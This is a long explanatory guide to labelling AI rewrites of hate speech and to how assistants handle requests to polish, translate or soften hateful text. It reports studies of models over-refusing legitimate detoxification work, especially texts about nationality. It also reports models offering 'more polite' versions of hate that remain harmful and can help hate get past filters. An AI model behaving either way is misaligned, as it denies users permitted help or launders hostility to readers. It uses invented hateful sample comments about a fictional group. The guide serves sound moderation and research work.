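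### Four outcomes

The two answers from the checking stage, one about offence and one about meaning, give four outcomes, and each calls for a different response.

| Offence removed? | Meaning kept? | Outcome | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Repair | Accept the rewrite. |
| Yes | No | Replacement: a harmless text that says something else | Tell the writer what is missing. |
| No | Yes | Residual offence: the hostile message in politer words | Reject the rewrite, and check whether the source text is non-detoxifiable. |
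| No | No | Distortion: a different offensive message | Reject the rewrite, and look for a fault in the tool. |

Toxicity laundering happens when someone mistakes a rewrite that is still offensive for a successful one. This mistake is easier to make when a single grade covers different kinds of failure. For non-detoxifiable texts, raters in the *DetoxLLM* study gave toxic and generic statements the same bad grade, so a hateful rewrite and a bland one could look the same in the results.

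Checking meaning without checking offence is worse. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) built a dataset of rewritten hate speech by asking a language model whether each rewrite kept the original meaning and discarding those it said did not. When the message itself is hateful, this step removes harmless rewrites and keeps those that are still offensive, so only the toxicity check can catch them.

The researchers also counted two texts as having the same meaning if their similarity score was above 0.70. No fixed cut-off reliably shows that a rewrite kept the meaning. Every rewrite in AraDetox scored above 0.70 on a different similarity model, yet human annotators judged that 7% to 14% of the checked rewrites had lost the original meaning.

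The four outcomes also allow a consistency check. A non-detoxifiable text cannot be repaired, so an annotator who answers "yes" to both questions about the polite Velian rewrite has made a mistake.

El-Haj's results would benefit from this check. The source posts came from ten collections of hate speech and abuse, and the models were told to preserve each post's target and stance. Annotators judged that Gemini's rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic removed the offence in 92.9% of cases and kept the meaning in 92.6%. If both figures cover the same rewrites, at least 85% were judged to do both. A rewrite can plausibly do both for an insult like "you are the dog, you pig", which one rewrite turned into a criticism of the person's behaviour. This is harder to believe when a post's whole stance is hostility to a group, and the annotators may have judged some of those rewrites on wording alone.

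### The label record

A label of "toxic" or "clean" leaves out most of what the next person needs to know. The following record has eight fields.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Tone | Civil or uncivil |
| Content | Tolerant or intolerant, under the written definition |
| Implied statement | One plain sentence, or "none" |
| Target | The group or person that the text is about |
| Meaning preservation | Kept, partly kept or lost, with a note of anything new |
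| Strategy used | Deletion, substitution, rephrasing, softening, recasting as opinion, other or unknown |
| Confidence | How many annotators chose the content label before any discussion |
| Action | Accept, accept with a warning, reject, or send for review |

Here is the record for four rewrites of the Velian comment. The confidence figures are invented and assume five annotators.

| Field | "Keep those Velians out of our schools." | "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." | "I am worried about safety in our schools." | "Velian families should pay higher school fees." |
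|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Uncivil | Civil | Civil | Civil |
| Content | Intolerant | Intolerant | Tolerant | Intolerant |
| Implied statement | Velians do not belong in our schools. | Velian children are dangerous, so our schools should keep them out. | None | Velians do not deserve equal access to school. |
| Target | Velians | Velian children | None | Velian families |
| Meaning preservation | Partly kept; "vermin" is gone | Partly kept; "safer" is new | Lost | Lost; the demand is new |
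| Strategy used | Deletion | Softening, recasting as opinion | Other | Other |
| Confidence | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Action | Reject | Reject | Accept with a warning | Reject |

The third record assumes a neutral setting. Under the question "Should we admit Velian children?" its implied statement and content label would both change.

The strategy field can help developers find where a tool goes wrong. If most of the remaining offence comes from recasting claims as opinions, they can restrict that strategy and leave the other strategies alone.

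A count of annotators is a more useful measure of confidence than a language model's estimate of its own certainty. *Jagged Judges* cites earlier work showing that such estimates tend to be too high.

### Separating tone from content

The tone and content fields follow the distinction between incivility and intolerance. The best recent test of whether annotators can apply this distinction is by Herrmann and colleagues, who took a random sample of 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a widely used collection where each meme is labeled only as hateful or not. They added two labels to each meme, civil or uncivil and tolerant or intolerant. Annotators chose these labels using a list of subtypes, including vulgarity and personal attacks for incivility, and racism and threats to individual rights for intolerance.

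Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled every meme. They then met to align their interpretations, relabelled the memes on which the experts had disagreed, and settled the final labels by majority vote. The experts agreed with each other on 88% of incivility labels and 90% of intolerance labels, but each agreed with the non-expert on only 67% to 71% of labels. The experts' extra round may explain some of the gap, but distinguishing incivility from intolerance clearly takes practice.

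Herrmann and colleagues then compared the original "hateful" label with their own labels. It agreed with "intolerant" on 89% of memes, with a correlation of 0.76, and with "uncivil" on 80%, with a correlation of 0.59. So the original annotators had mostly responded to content, partly because the definition they followed mentions calls for exclusion and segregation.

The published figures also make it possible to estimate how those annotators treated polite intolerance, the category that matters most for rewrites. "Intolerant" matched the original label 89% of the time, and "both intolerant and uncivil" matched it 88% of the time. These two definitions give different answers only for memes that are intolerant but civil, which make up 6% of the sample. If h is the share of those memes that the original annotators called hateful, then

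0.06 × (2h − 1) = 0.89 − 0.88

which gives h ≈ 0.58. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The same method works for the other combinations.

| Tone and content | Share of memes | Estimated share originally labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 50% | About 5% |
| Uncivil and tolerant | 13% | About 20% |
| Civil and intolerant | 6% | About 60% |
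| Uncivil and intolerant | 31% | Nearly 90% |

So the old label tracks intolerance well overall but much less well when the tone is civil. Topic may also play a part, because the original annotators called only 35% of politically intolerant memes hateful, compared with 92% of racist ones, and political memes may be more civil. Either way, a single "hateful" label is least reliable on the polite rewrites a developer would use it to check.

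### Writing the implied statement

The implied statement is the hardest field to fill in and probably the most useful, since one model tested on SoftHateBench missed far less hostility when given the unstated premise.

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to collect such statements from crowd workers. Its central example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Nothing in it is rude, but most listeners take it to imply that women are less qualified. Three workers read each of 44,671 posts and said whether it was offensive, whether the author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. If they thought the post might be offensive, they also said whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group, wrote two to four stereotypes in a simple form such as "women are …", and guessed whether the author belonged to the group.

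That order is a problem for polite rewrites. A worker who sees nothing offensive in the Velian rewrite answers "no" to the first question and never reaches the question about implications. The label record should reverse the order so that annotators write the implied statement before deciding whether the content is intolerant.

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, applied the method to implicit hate. They collected tweets from the accounts of US hate groups and filtered out those with openly hateful wording. For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, two annotators named the target and wrote the implied statement. In one tweet, a user asked how Mexico was doing these days and said that people come to a white-majority country because they couldn't build one. An annotator wrote the implied statement as "mexicans are incompetent".

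ElSherief and colleagues also sorted the tweets into six types: white grievance, incitement, inferiority, irony, stereotypes, and threats. Threats include taking away rights or opportunities, even without mentioning violence, as in "All immigration of non-whites should be ended". The polite Velian rewrite fits this type because it would take away a school place, and it also fits stereotypes because it presents the children as dangerous. Labeling it with only one type would leave out the other.

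The sentence pattern needs a small change, though. "Velian children are dangerous" follows the form used in both studies, but it leaves out what the writer wants done. Annotators should be free to add that demand, such as "so our schools should keep them out".

Sorting implicit hate into types is also difficult. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants on seven practice batches. The assistants' agreement reached a kappa of 0.61 and was 0.55 in a second test halfway through.

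Both projects collected implied statements only for texts that someone had already judged offensive or hateful, so they can't show how often annotators would find a hostile meaning in an innocent text. A labelling team can find out by mixing ordinary complaints about schools into the queue and counting how often annotators write something other than "none".

### Reading blind first, then the pair

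The combined rule requires one judgement made before seeing the source text and another that takes it into account. Each annotator can provide both by following the order of the checking procedure. They first read the rewrite alone, write the implied statement, and label tone, content and target. The software locks these answers before showing the source text. They then read the two texts together, fill in meaning preservation and strategy, and add a second implied statement if the first one missed something.

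The software should store the second statement alongside the first. If annotators see the hostility only after reading the source text, the team has to ask whether the rewrite's real readers would see it. Suvarna and colleagues similarly showed annotators each post alone before showing it with its conversation, to avoid biasing them.

Using different people for the two readings makes it less likely that one judgment will influence the other, but it costs more. Protasov and colleagues describe an earlier Russian dataset for which one group of workers checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and another checked whether it was still toxic. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it passed both checks with at least 90% agreement.

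The layout of the form can change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an experiment where annotators labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or both. They found hate speech in 46.6% of the tweets when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. Herrmann and colleagues read this paper as showing that annotators agree best when they classify tone and content together, which is a reason to put the tone and content fields on the same screen.

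The texts annotators have just read can also affect their labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed texts seemed more objective after several highly subjective ones. Similarly, a run of crude abuse could make the polite Velian rewrite look mild. Giving each annotator the texts in a different random order keeps this effect from pushing everyone's label for the same rewrite in the same direction, though it doesn't remove the effect.

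### Annotators from the targeted group

Some of the people labelling the Velian rewrites should be Velian, because they are more likely to recognise a local code and would have to live with the policy. They won't always judge more strictly than the other labellers.

Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings for each post, three from members of the group it mentioned and three from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, especially for posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

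Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as correct, which makes sense if the question is whether a post would be toxic to that group. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders treats each group as if its members all thought alike. For example, a Velian head teacher and a Velian teenager may well disagree about whether a post is toxic.

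Recruiting the right people may not be enough either. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate posts much like the polite Velian rewrite. The 30 posts were about immigration, religion or gender and contained no slurs or open attacks. The researchers wrote them to pass as policy concerns or cultural commentary while echoing the language of exclusionary groups. Half the annotators had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated, and half did not.

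Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read a short story about a local dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own lives. The chatbot then wrote a summary of their experience, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled without this preparation. On a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), the average rating was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it. Having relevant experience made no detectable difference to harm ratings.

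The annotators' written reasons suggest why. People who consider only the literal wording can easily miss polite hostility. In a sample from 24 annotators, 41% of the reasons from the group that didn't see the conversation relied only on the literal wording, compared with 13% from the group that saw it.

The conversation may also have hinted that the researchers wanted higher ratings. Munir and colleagues reply that a hint should have made annotators agree more, but they agreed less. That is a fair point, though people can respond to the same hint differently. The study is also small, and its posts were deliberately difficult. Still, it makes sense to ask annotators to consider who would be affected before they choose a label. The conversation and other preliminaries raised the median session from 44 to 51 minutes and led some people to disclose painful experiences, so a team that copies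 the method should pay for that time and let people skip questions.

### What kappa measures

Teams usually report how well their annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of texts that got the same label, but two annotators who call nearly everything clean will agree often even if they hardly read the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, gives the formula

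κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose two annotators label 100 rewrites and each flags 50 as offensive. They agree that 45 are offensive and 45 are clean, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

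Now suppose offensive rewrites are rarer. Each annotator flags 10, and they agree on 5 offensive and 85 clean rewrites. Pₒ is still 0.90, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The low figure reflects a real problem, since each annotator missed half of what the other flagged. But kappa also depends on how common offensive rewrites are, so kappas from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

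Sap and colleagues had workers guess whether an author belonged to the targeted group. The workers agreed 94% of the time, but nearly all the answers were "no", and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17. Alpha is related to kappa and can handle any number of annotators, missing answers and ordered scales. James also describes Gwet's AC1, which tends to be more stable when one label dominates. A team checking mostly clean rewrites should report raw agreement next to kappa, with a confidence interval.

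High agreement between annotators doesn't mean their labels are right. Two annotators who both think polite text can't be offensive will both label the Velian rewrite inoffensive. El-Haj's annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether the offence was gone. This shows that they applied the same standard, but not that the standard covered content.

### When to keep disagreement

Low agreement can mean that the instructions are unclear, the annotators need more training, or the question is a matter of judgement. Only the last is a reason to keep the disagreement, and the implied statements can help identify those cases.

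Suppose one annotator labels "Our schools were safer five years ago" as "Velian children have made our schools dangerous" and another labels it "none". They have understood the sentence differently, perhaps because only one knows when Velian children enrolled. The team should tell both annotators when the children enrolled and ask them to label the sentence again.

If both annotators write the same implied statement but choose different content labels, they are applying different standards. The team should check whether the written definition settles which label applies. If it doesn't, a vote would only hide the disagreement.

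A majority vote can also hide the judgments of the annotators who know most. Suppose four of five Velian annotators call a rewrite intolerant, and none of ten other annotators do. The majority label is "tolerant", by 11 to 4. If the record keeps the counts for each group, a moderator can see the pattern and send the rewrite for review. A developer can also choose a threshold later, which matters because models learn from the final label.

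Delaval and colleagues avoided majority voting for a similar reason. They relied on a few qualified annotators so that a large panel wouldn't hide minority views, and they acknowledge that their dataset reflects a particular viewpoint. Using so few annotators makes the labels consistent, but users of the dataset can't see who would have objected.

Disagreement between annotators is informative only up to a point. In the study by Munir and colleagues, agreement (alpha) was 0.11 without the conversation and 0.07 with it, barely above chance. They argue that agreement was low because they chose posts that people would read differently. They may be right, but careless labelling would produce equally low agreement, so a team that keeps conflicting labels should also keep the annotators' reasons.

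### Hard cases

A person who quotes hate speech isn't necessarily endorsing it. "The leaflet says 'Velians are vermin'. Please report it to the council" contains the worst words in the Velian comment, but the writer is objecting to them and asking for help. The content label should reflect what the writer endorses, so here it is "tolerant". A rewrite such as "The leaflet criticises Velians" loses the meaning, because the council can't learn from it what the leaflet said. El-Haj lists losing evidence of abuse among the risks of automatic detoxification.

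Counter-speech, which challenges or condemns hate, is often rude. "Velian kids aren't a danger, you racist idiot" is uncivil but tolerant, and its target is the person it answers. Delaval and colleagues' annotators hesitated over a similar case, in which a user's insults seemed to be a response to harassment. An annotator needs to see the earlier comment to be sure. If the reply attacks the other person's ethnicity or religion, it is also intolerant, even if its cause is good.

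Reclaimed terms are harder to label because the label depends on who is speaking. Suppose young Velians have started printing "Vermin and proud" on T-shirts. A tool that changes this to "Velian and proud" removes the joke and the defiance. Many Velians would say there was no offence to remove, though others may hate the slogan. Annotators shouldn't guess the speaker's identity from the text, since alpha for that question was low in *Social Bias Frames*. If the platform doesn't know who is speaking, the record should include that fact and the split among Velian annotators, and the text should be sent for review.

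A sincere policy argument can be the hardest case to label. Someone who writes "Schools with many new Velian pupils need more language teachers before they admit any others" may want Velian children to get proper lessons, or may want a respectable reason to keep the next ones out. The posts in the study by Munir and colleagues show that people can write hostile text to sound exactly like policy, so a reasonable tone doesn't reveal which motive the writer has. But treating every argument about Velian pupils as disguised hate would make it impossible to discuss how to teach them.

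The annotator should write both implied statements and note which words support each. "Need more language teachers" supports the kinder reading, and "before they admit any others" fits either one. If the source text is "Those bloody Velians are vermin. Keep them out of our schools", it favours the hostile reading, but readers of the rewrite don't see it. Unless the setting makes the hostile reading clear to them, the annotator should label the content "tolerant" with low confidence and meaning preservation "lost", because the rewrite adds an argument for hiring teachers that isn't in the source text.

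## What an AI assistant should do when asked to rewrite hateful text

When someone asks a chatbot for a more polite version of the Velian comment, the request is ordinary but the text is hateful. The same conflict arises with requests to polish, translate or summarise such a text. If an assistant considers only the request, it will help anyone, including a writer who wants to get hate past a filter, but if it considers only the text, it will turn away a moderator who needs a translation.

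### From "never refuse" to a limited exception

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, said the assistant should "never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" that a user supplied. Paraphrasing was one of the examples. This exception applied only if the user pasted or uploaded the text, rather than just linking to it, and the result added no significant new information. It took priority over the rules listed before it, including one against slurs and unsolicited profanity. Discouraging hate was a default that users and developers could override. Read literally, the draft required the assistant to soften the Velian comment.

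OpenAI also told the assistant to change only what the user asked it to change. In a chat, it could alert the user that the text needed other changes, but when another program would use the output, it was to make the requested changes without comment. A platform rewriting comments in bulk would therefore have received a polite Velian comment with no warning.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the three kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI set out in February 2025. Prohibited content covers only sexual content involving minors, which the assistant must not produce even by transforming a user's text. The assistant may transform restricted content, which includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, and sensitive content, which includes erotica and gore.

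The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) keeps the three kinds but commits the assistant to less. The assistant should comply with "limited requests" to transform a text, using only material from the user's input. It must not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, and that simpler tools can translate it or correct its spelling. It also points out that content moderation and annotation depend on this kind of work.

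OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, both partly about teenage users. The August update also clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could apply to a claim that Velian children make schools unsafe. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on hate or transformation.

### Whether the rules cover polite hate

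OpenAI's October 2025 rule on hateful content forbids slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes" a protected group. Calling Velians vermin clearly breaks this rule. The polite rewrite calls courteously for their exclusion, so it breaks the rule only if such a call is demeaning. OpenAI's examples suggest that it is.

In one OpenAI example, a user wants an advertisement for a "fun and active" roommate with the condition "No white people". The assistant should write the advertisement, leave out the condition and explain why. In a matching example, the condition is "No parents", and the assistant should include it. Both advertisements are friendly in tone but exclude different groups, so OpenAI is judging their content.

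But the roommate advertisement is a new text, whereas the Velian comment already exists and might fall under the transformation exception. That exception applies to restricted and sensitive content and overrides no other policy, so the assistant may paraphrase the comment if hate counts as sensitive content, but not if it falls under a separate policy. OpenAI places the rule on hateful content after the heading for sensitive content, which suggests that hate is included, but the introduction to that part mentions only erotica and gore as examples. The order of the headings is a weak basis for such an important distinction.

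Even on that reading, the exception shouldn't cover "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children", because "safer" adds an accusation that wasn't in the original. "Please keep Velian children out of our schools" adds nothing and might qualify, though it is just as exclusionary.

OpenAI's reasons for the exception also don't apply well to hateful text. The risk from a list of private phone numbers depends mostly on who has it, so reformatting the list for someone who already has it changes little. But hateful text does much of its harm when other people read it, and a rewrite would give the writer of the crude Velian comment a version that a forum will publish.

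Another clause treats disallowed content "in disguised form" as equivalent to the content itself. OpenAI's examples are text written backwards, in code or in another language. Polite wording isn't among them, but the list ends with "etc.", and readers can understand a polite call for exclusion more easily than a coded one. Unlike encoding, though, paraphrasing may change the meaning, so someone has to judge whether the message is still the same. Writing out the statement that the rewrite implies can help. If it still implies that schools should keep Velian children out, it is the same content in disguised form.

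Treating polite hate as hate wouldn't settle whether an assistant may write it. OpenAI's transformation exception expressly permits translating and encoding, and it is unclear whether the exception covers hateful text. OpenAI could resolve this by stating that the exception doesn't permit making a hateful claim more acceptable to readers.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, while OpenAI maintains more detailed guidelines. A principle such as avoiding harm can apply to politely worded hate even if nobody planned for that case. But a user can't look up in advance how the assistant will handle a request, and two readers may apply the principle differently.

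Neither kind of document guarantees what a model will do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) introduces a set of tests for how well models follow it.

### What models do with harmful text in harmless tasks

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this conflict in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They used a language model without safety training to answer harmful questions, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They then asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks with each answer, including translation, polishing, summarising and story writing. The same classifier judged whether each of the 12,213 responses per model was harmful.

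Chu and colleagues found average harmful-response rates of 0.512 for translation, 0.400 for summarising and 0.319 for polishing. When they asked for new posts on the same topic, the rate was 0.071. Tasks that made more use of the supplied text generally had higher rates.

These averages cover ten categories, including self-harm, sex and violence, and the models were much more careful with hate. On average, a hate text led to a harmful response in 0.883 of the nine tasks (about 10%), compared with 4.813 (53%) for graphic violence. The rate for hate was about 3% for GPT-4 Turbo, 15% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Gemini 3 Pro. A newer model is therefore not necessarily stricter, though OpenAI and Google have released newer models since this comparison.

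The figures for polite hate could be too low. A model can refuse to polish the text or soften it so much that the classifier no longer flags it, and both lower the harmful-response rate. The human annotators were also lenient in unclear cases. They labelled "You should go back to [region]" as non-harmful because its meaning depends on context.

The annotators also noticed that some models refused to translate a text and offered "a more polite version" that was still harmful. Chu and colleagues suspect that the models do this because the human raters who helped train them preferred alternatives to plain refusals. In the Velian case, offering a polite version would be worse than translating or refusing, because a council officer who asked for a translation would get a politer comment than the resident wrote, and a resident who wanted to spread the comment would get one that was easier to publish.

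The study's requests were artificial, so it can't show how often this happens in real use. The texts were artificial too, but a comparison using 184 rewritten posts from the forum 4chan suggested that this made little difference.

### Asking the model to check first

Chu and colleagues then asked six older models to translate 94 hate texts, with and without an instruction to check the text for safety first. With the check, the harmful-response rate fell below 0.05 for five of the models and from 1.00 to 0.277 for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models nearly always refused to translate the texts they had judged harmful. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful text but don't always use that ability.

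That seems plausible, but every text in this test was hateful, so a model that refused to translate anything would have scored perfectly. A fair test would also include a Velian parent's angry letter and a news report that quotes the Velian comment.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give a reason to want that test. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They then separated a model's ability to tell the requests apart from its general readiness to refuse. With H for the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F for the share of safe ones, the two measures are

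d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

Prompts that emphasised refusing had an average c of 0.302, compared with 0.553 for prompts that emphasised answering. The differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ stays at 2.4 while c falls from 0.553 to 0.302, refusals of unsafe requests rise from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests rise from about 4% to 7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the share of requests that are safe.

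Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test the rewriting of hate speech, and they gave the three most advanced models only 28 to 30 requests each in this part of the study. Checking a particular text may also help more than a general instruction to be careful. Still, a developer who adds "check for hate first" should measure how often the assistant refuses to rewrite harmless texts, as well as how many fewer harmful texts it produces. The instruction should also specify what to look for. Asking "Does this text call for treating a group as less than equal?" is more likely to catch the polite Velian comment than asking "Is this text safe?"

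### People who need the hateful text

Chu and colleagues think a model should act like a conscientious professional and stop when it finds harmful material. They cite a translators' association whose code, they say, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest.

Many people need such material for good reasons, though. A moderator who doesn't read Velian can't judge a Velian post without a translation. A researcher may need thousands of hateful comments sorted by target, and a parent may want the police to understand a threatening leaflet. Refusing them protects nobody, since the hateful text already exists and they are trying to deal with it. OpenAI allows hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts and names moderation as a reason for its transformation exception.

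An assistant may be asked to translate a hateful leaflet for the police or a hateful post for a moderator. If it softens the translation, the police will underestimate how offensive the leaflet is, and the moderator may leave the post up. The translation should be as offensive as the original, and the assistant should make clear that the words are someone else's.

The assistant needs to consider how the output will be used. A user might want a translation for a complaint, to show what someone else said, or might want a comment polished to post under their own name, which would repeat the claim to a new audience. The assistant can't infer the purpose from the word "translate" alone, because someone could also want a hateful leaflet translated to distribute it in another language. Chu and colleagues mention a man convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda, whose activities included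 translating extremist books and videos.

### When models refuse to detoxify

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which models refuse to detoxify text. They gave nine models toxic texts from three English collections and told them to "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning". The models were mostly small or older, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and versions of Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Another model, Microsoft's Phi-4, judged the responses. Im and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or added unnecessary moral advice to its rewrite.

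| Collection | Texts used | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | About 20,000 | 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) | 16.9% (Mistral) |
| ParaDetox | About 15,000 | 3.7% (Mixtral) | 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain | About 12,000 | Not stated | 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox and the highest on HateXplain, so a developer can't judge how readily a model refuses from one dataset. HateXplain texts name social groups much more often than texts in the other datasets, which Im and colleagues think explains its higher refusal rates. Swearing seems to matter less, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word.

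Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts to see which targets led to more refusals. A ratio above 1 means the models refused those texts more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Social class, culture, sexual orientation, and race or ethnicity had ratios between 1.16 and 1.30. Gender and sex had the lowest, at 0.81. If a model refused 10% of texts overall, it would refuse about 16% of those targeting nationality and 8% of those targeting gender and sex.

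Refusal rates were lower for most of the other languages tested (French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean), but they varied by target. Political ideology was the category most affected by refusals in all of these languages except German.

A user who wants to tone down an argument about immigration is therefore less likely to get help than one who wants to tone down a sexist remark. That could be unfair to people from the targeted groups, who often have to deal with such texts. But the ratios don't show that the models refuse texts just because they mention a nationality. Refused texts were generally more toxic than average, and texts about nationality may more often contain claims that no rewrite can fix.

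Im and colleagues treat every request to detoxify as acceptable, so they count every refusal as a false refusal. Some of these refusals were probably right, because some toxic texts, such as the ParaDetox sentence about feminists, have no inoffensive version with the same meaning. A model told to preserve the meaning of such a text can only fail, refuse or explain the problem. If it rewrites the text and adds that the claim is still sexist, the judge may count the explanation as moralising, even though the user needs that information.

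Chu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model polishes a hateful text and the result is still harmful, while Im and colleagues count it as a failure when a model won't clean one up. A model that refused every request would do perfectly in the first study and as badly as possible in the second. A developer can avoid this conflict by first sorting the test texts, then counting refusals for detoxifiable texts and, for non-detoxifiable texts, rewrites that are still offensive and come without an explanation. Reporting both counts for each target group would also show whether the model is stricter about some groups than others.

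### Choosing a response

An assistant first has to work out how the user will use the rewrite. If the user wants to understand, report or study someone else's text, the assistant should rewrite it without changing its meaning. If the user will present the text as their own view, the assistant can follow the procedure for deciding whether to rewrite, block or leave a text alone, and check what its draft implies. If a platform would block the text, or the user insists on the offensive claim, the assistant should decline to reword it and offer to help with something specific.

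The right response to the Velian comment depends on the request.

| Request | Response | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate this for my complaint to the council." | Comply | A full translation that keeps "vermin" and the demand to exclude Velians |
| "Write a polite version for our moderators' training course." | Rewrite and say what still offends | "I respectfully feel our schools would be safer without Velian children." This still calls for excluding children because of their ethnicity, and "safer" presents them as a danger. |
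| "I'm furious. Help me calm this down before I post it." | Offer a version that drops the claim | "I am angry about what is happening at our school." This leaves out what you wrote about Velians. If something happened, I can help you describe it. |
| "Reword this so the forum's filter lets it through." | Decline | I won't reword this, because it would still call for keeping Velian children out of school. I can help you write to the school about a particular problem. |

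The note in the second reply belongs there because moderators taking the course need to learn why the polite sentence is hostile. A user could lie about the course and delete the note, but the risk from one sentence is small because most people could write a similar one themselves. If the user asks for 500 versions, each in a different local voice, the results would be more useful for flooding a forum than for teaching a class, so the assistant should decline unless it has better evidence of the purpose.

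The third reply mentions only the anger the user has already expressed, without inventing a worry about safety. Naming the omitted claim tells the user that the rewrite changed the meaning, as the meaning-change warning in DetoxLLM does.

Drafts that propose disputed policies need a different reply. If a user writes a crude draft calling for separate language classes for Velian pupils, the assistant could state the proposal plainly and add that readers may see it as segregation. The user can then change the proposal or defend it. Refusing would conflict with OpenAI's instruction not to censor topics in ways that shut viewpoints out of public life.

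Many harmless requests contain alarming words, and a cautious model might refuse them for that reason. The assistant should rewrite the Velian parent's angry message, which mentions bigots, in a calmer tone and keep the demand.

### Cooling down or getting published

A request for "a more polite version" may come from someone who wants to cool down or from someone who wants to make hate publishable. OpenAI tells its assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Its rules on illicit behaviour also forbid asking about a user's intent just to decide whether to refuse. That ban is sensible because a person with bad intentions can lie and an innocent person may resent the question. The assistant can still ask what happened at the school, because the answer will improve the text.

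Users sometimes reveal why they want a rewrite without being asked. A user who mentions a filter, a previous removal or a wish to "sound reasonable so they can't ban me", or who wants many versions for different accounts, has described a problem with getting the text published. A user who writes "before I send something I regret", or who asks whether the message is unfair, probably wants to cool down.

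Swearing and anger are poor evidence, because people who need to cool down are usually angry. The user's nationality, religion and politics shouldn't count at all.

The user's reaction to a version without the hostile claim is often more informative. Suppose that one in ten people who ask for a softer Velian comment want publishable hate, and the rest want to calm down. Suppose also that 80% of the first group reject the version without the claim, compared with 20% of the second. These numbers are invented. After a rejection, the odds that the user wants publishable hate are

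(1 × 0.80) : (9 × 0.20) = 0.80 : 1.80

which is a probability of about 31%. The user is still more likely to belong to the second group, perhaps because the assistant's version was bland or missed the real complaint. The assistant should therefore try once more to find out what the complaint is. If the user then asks for wording that will get past the filter, and people in the first group are 30 times as likely to ask for that, the probability rises to about 93%.

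A person can also want both things. An angry resident may sincerely regret the word "vermin" and still believe that Velian children should go elsewhere. The resident isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a polite version of the demand would affect Velian families just as a committed propagandist's would. The assistant should therefore use evidence of intent to decide how warmly to reply and how much other help to offer, but use the implied statement to decide whether to supply the rewrite.

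### When no one is there to read the warning

These responses depend on a person reading what the assistant writes. If a platform's software sends comments to a model and automatically publishes the output, an explanation could end up in the published comment, and a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" could appear under the user's name.

The developer should have the model return separate fields for the rewrite, the decision, the implied statement and anything the rewrite left out. The software can then publish a successful rewrite, show the original writer a warning, or send a doubtful case to a moderator. If the model declines, the rewrite field should stay empty. For the Velian comment, the decision would be "decline", with the implied statement "Our schools should keep Velian children out" as the reason.

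## How platform rules and AI-editing notices apply to rewritten text

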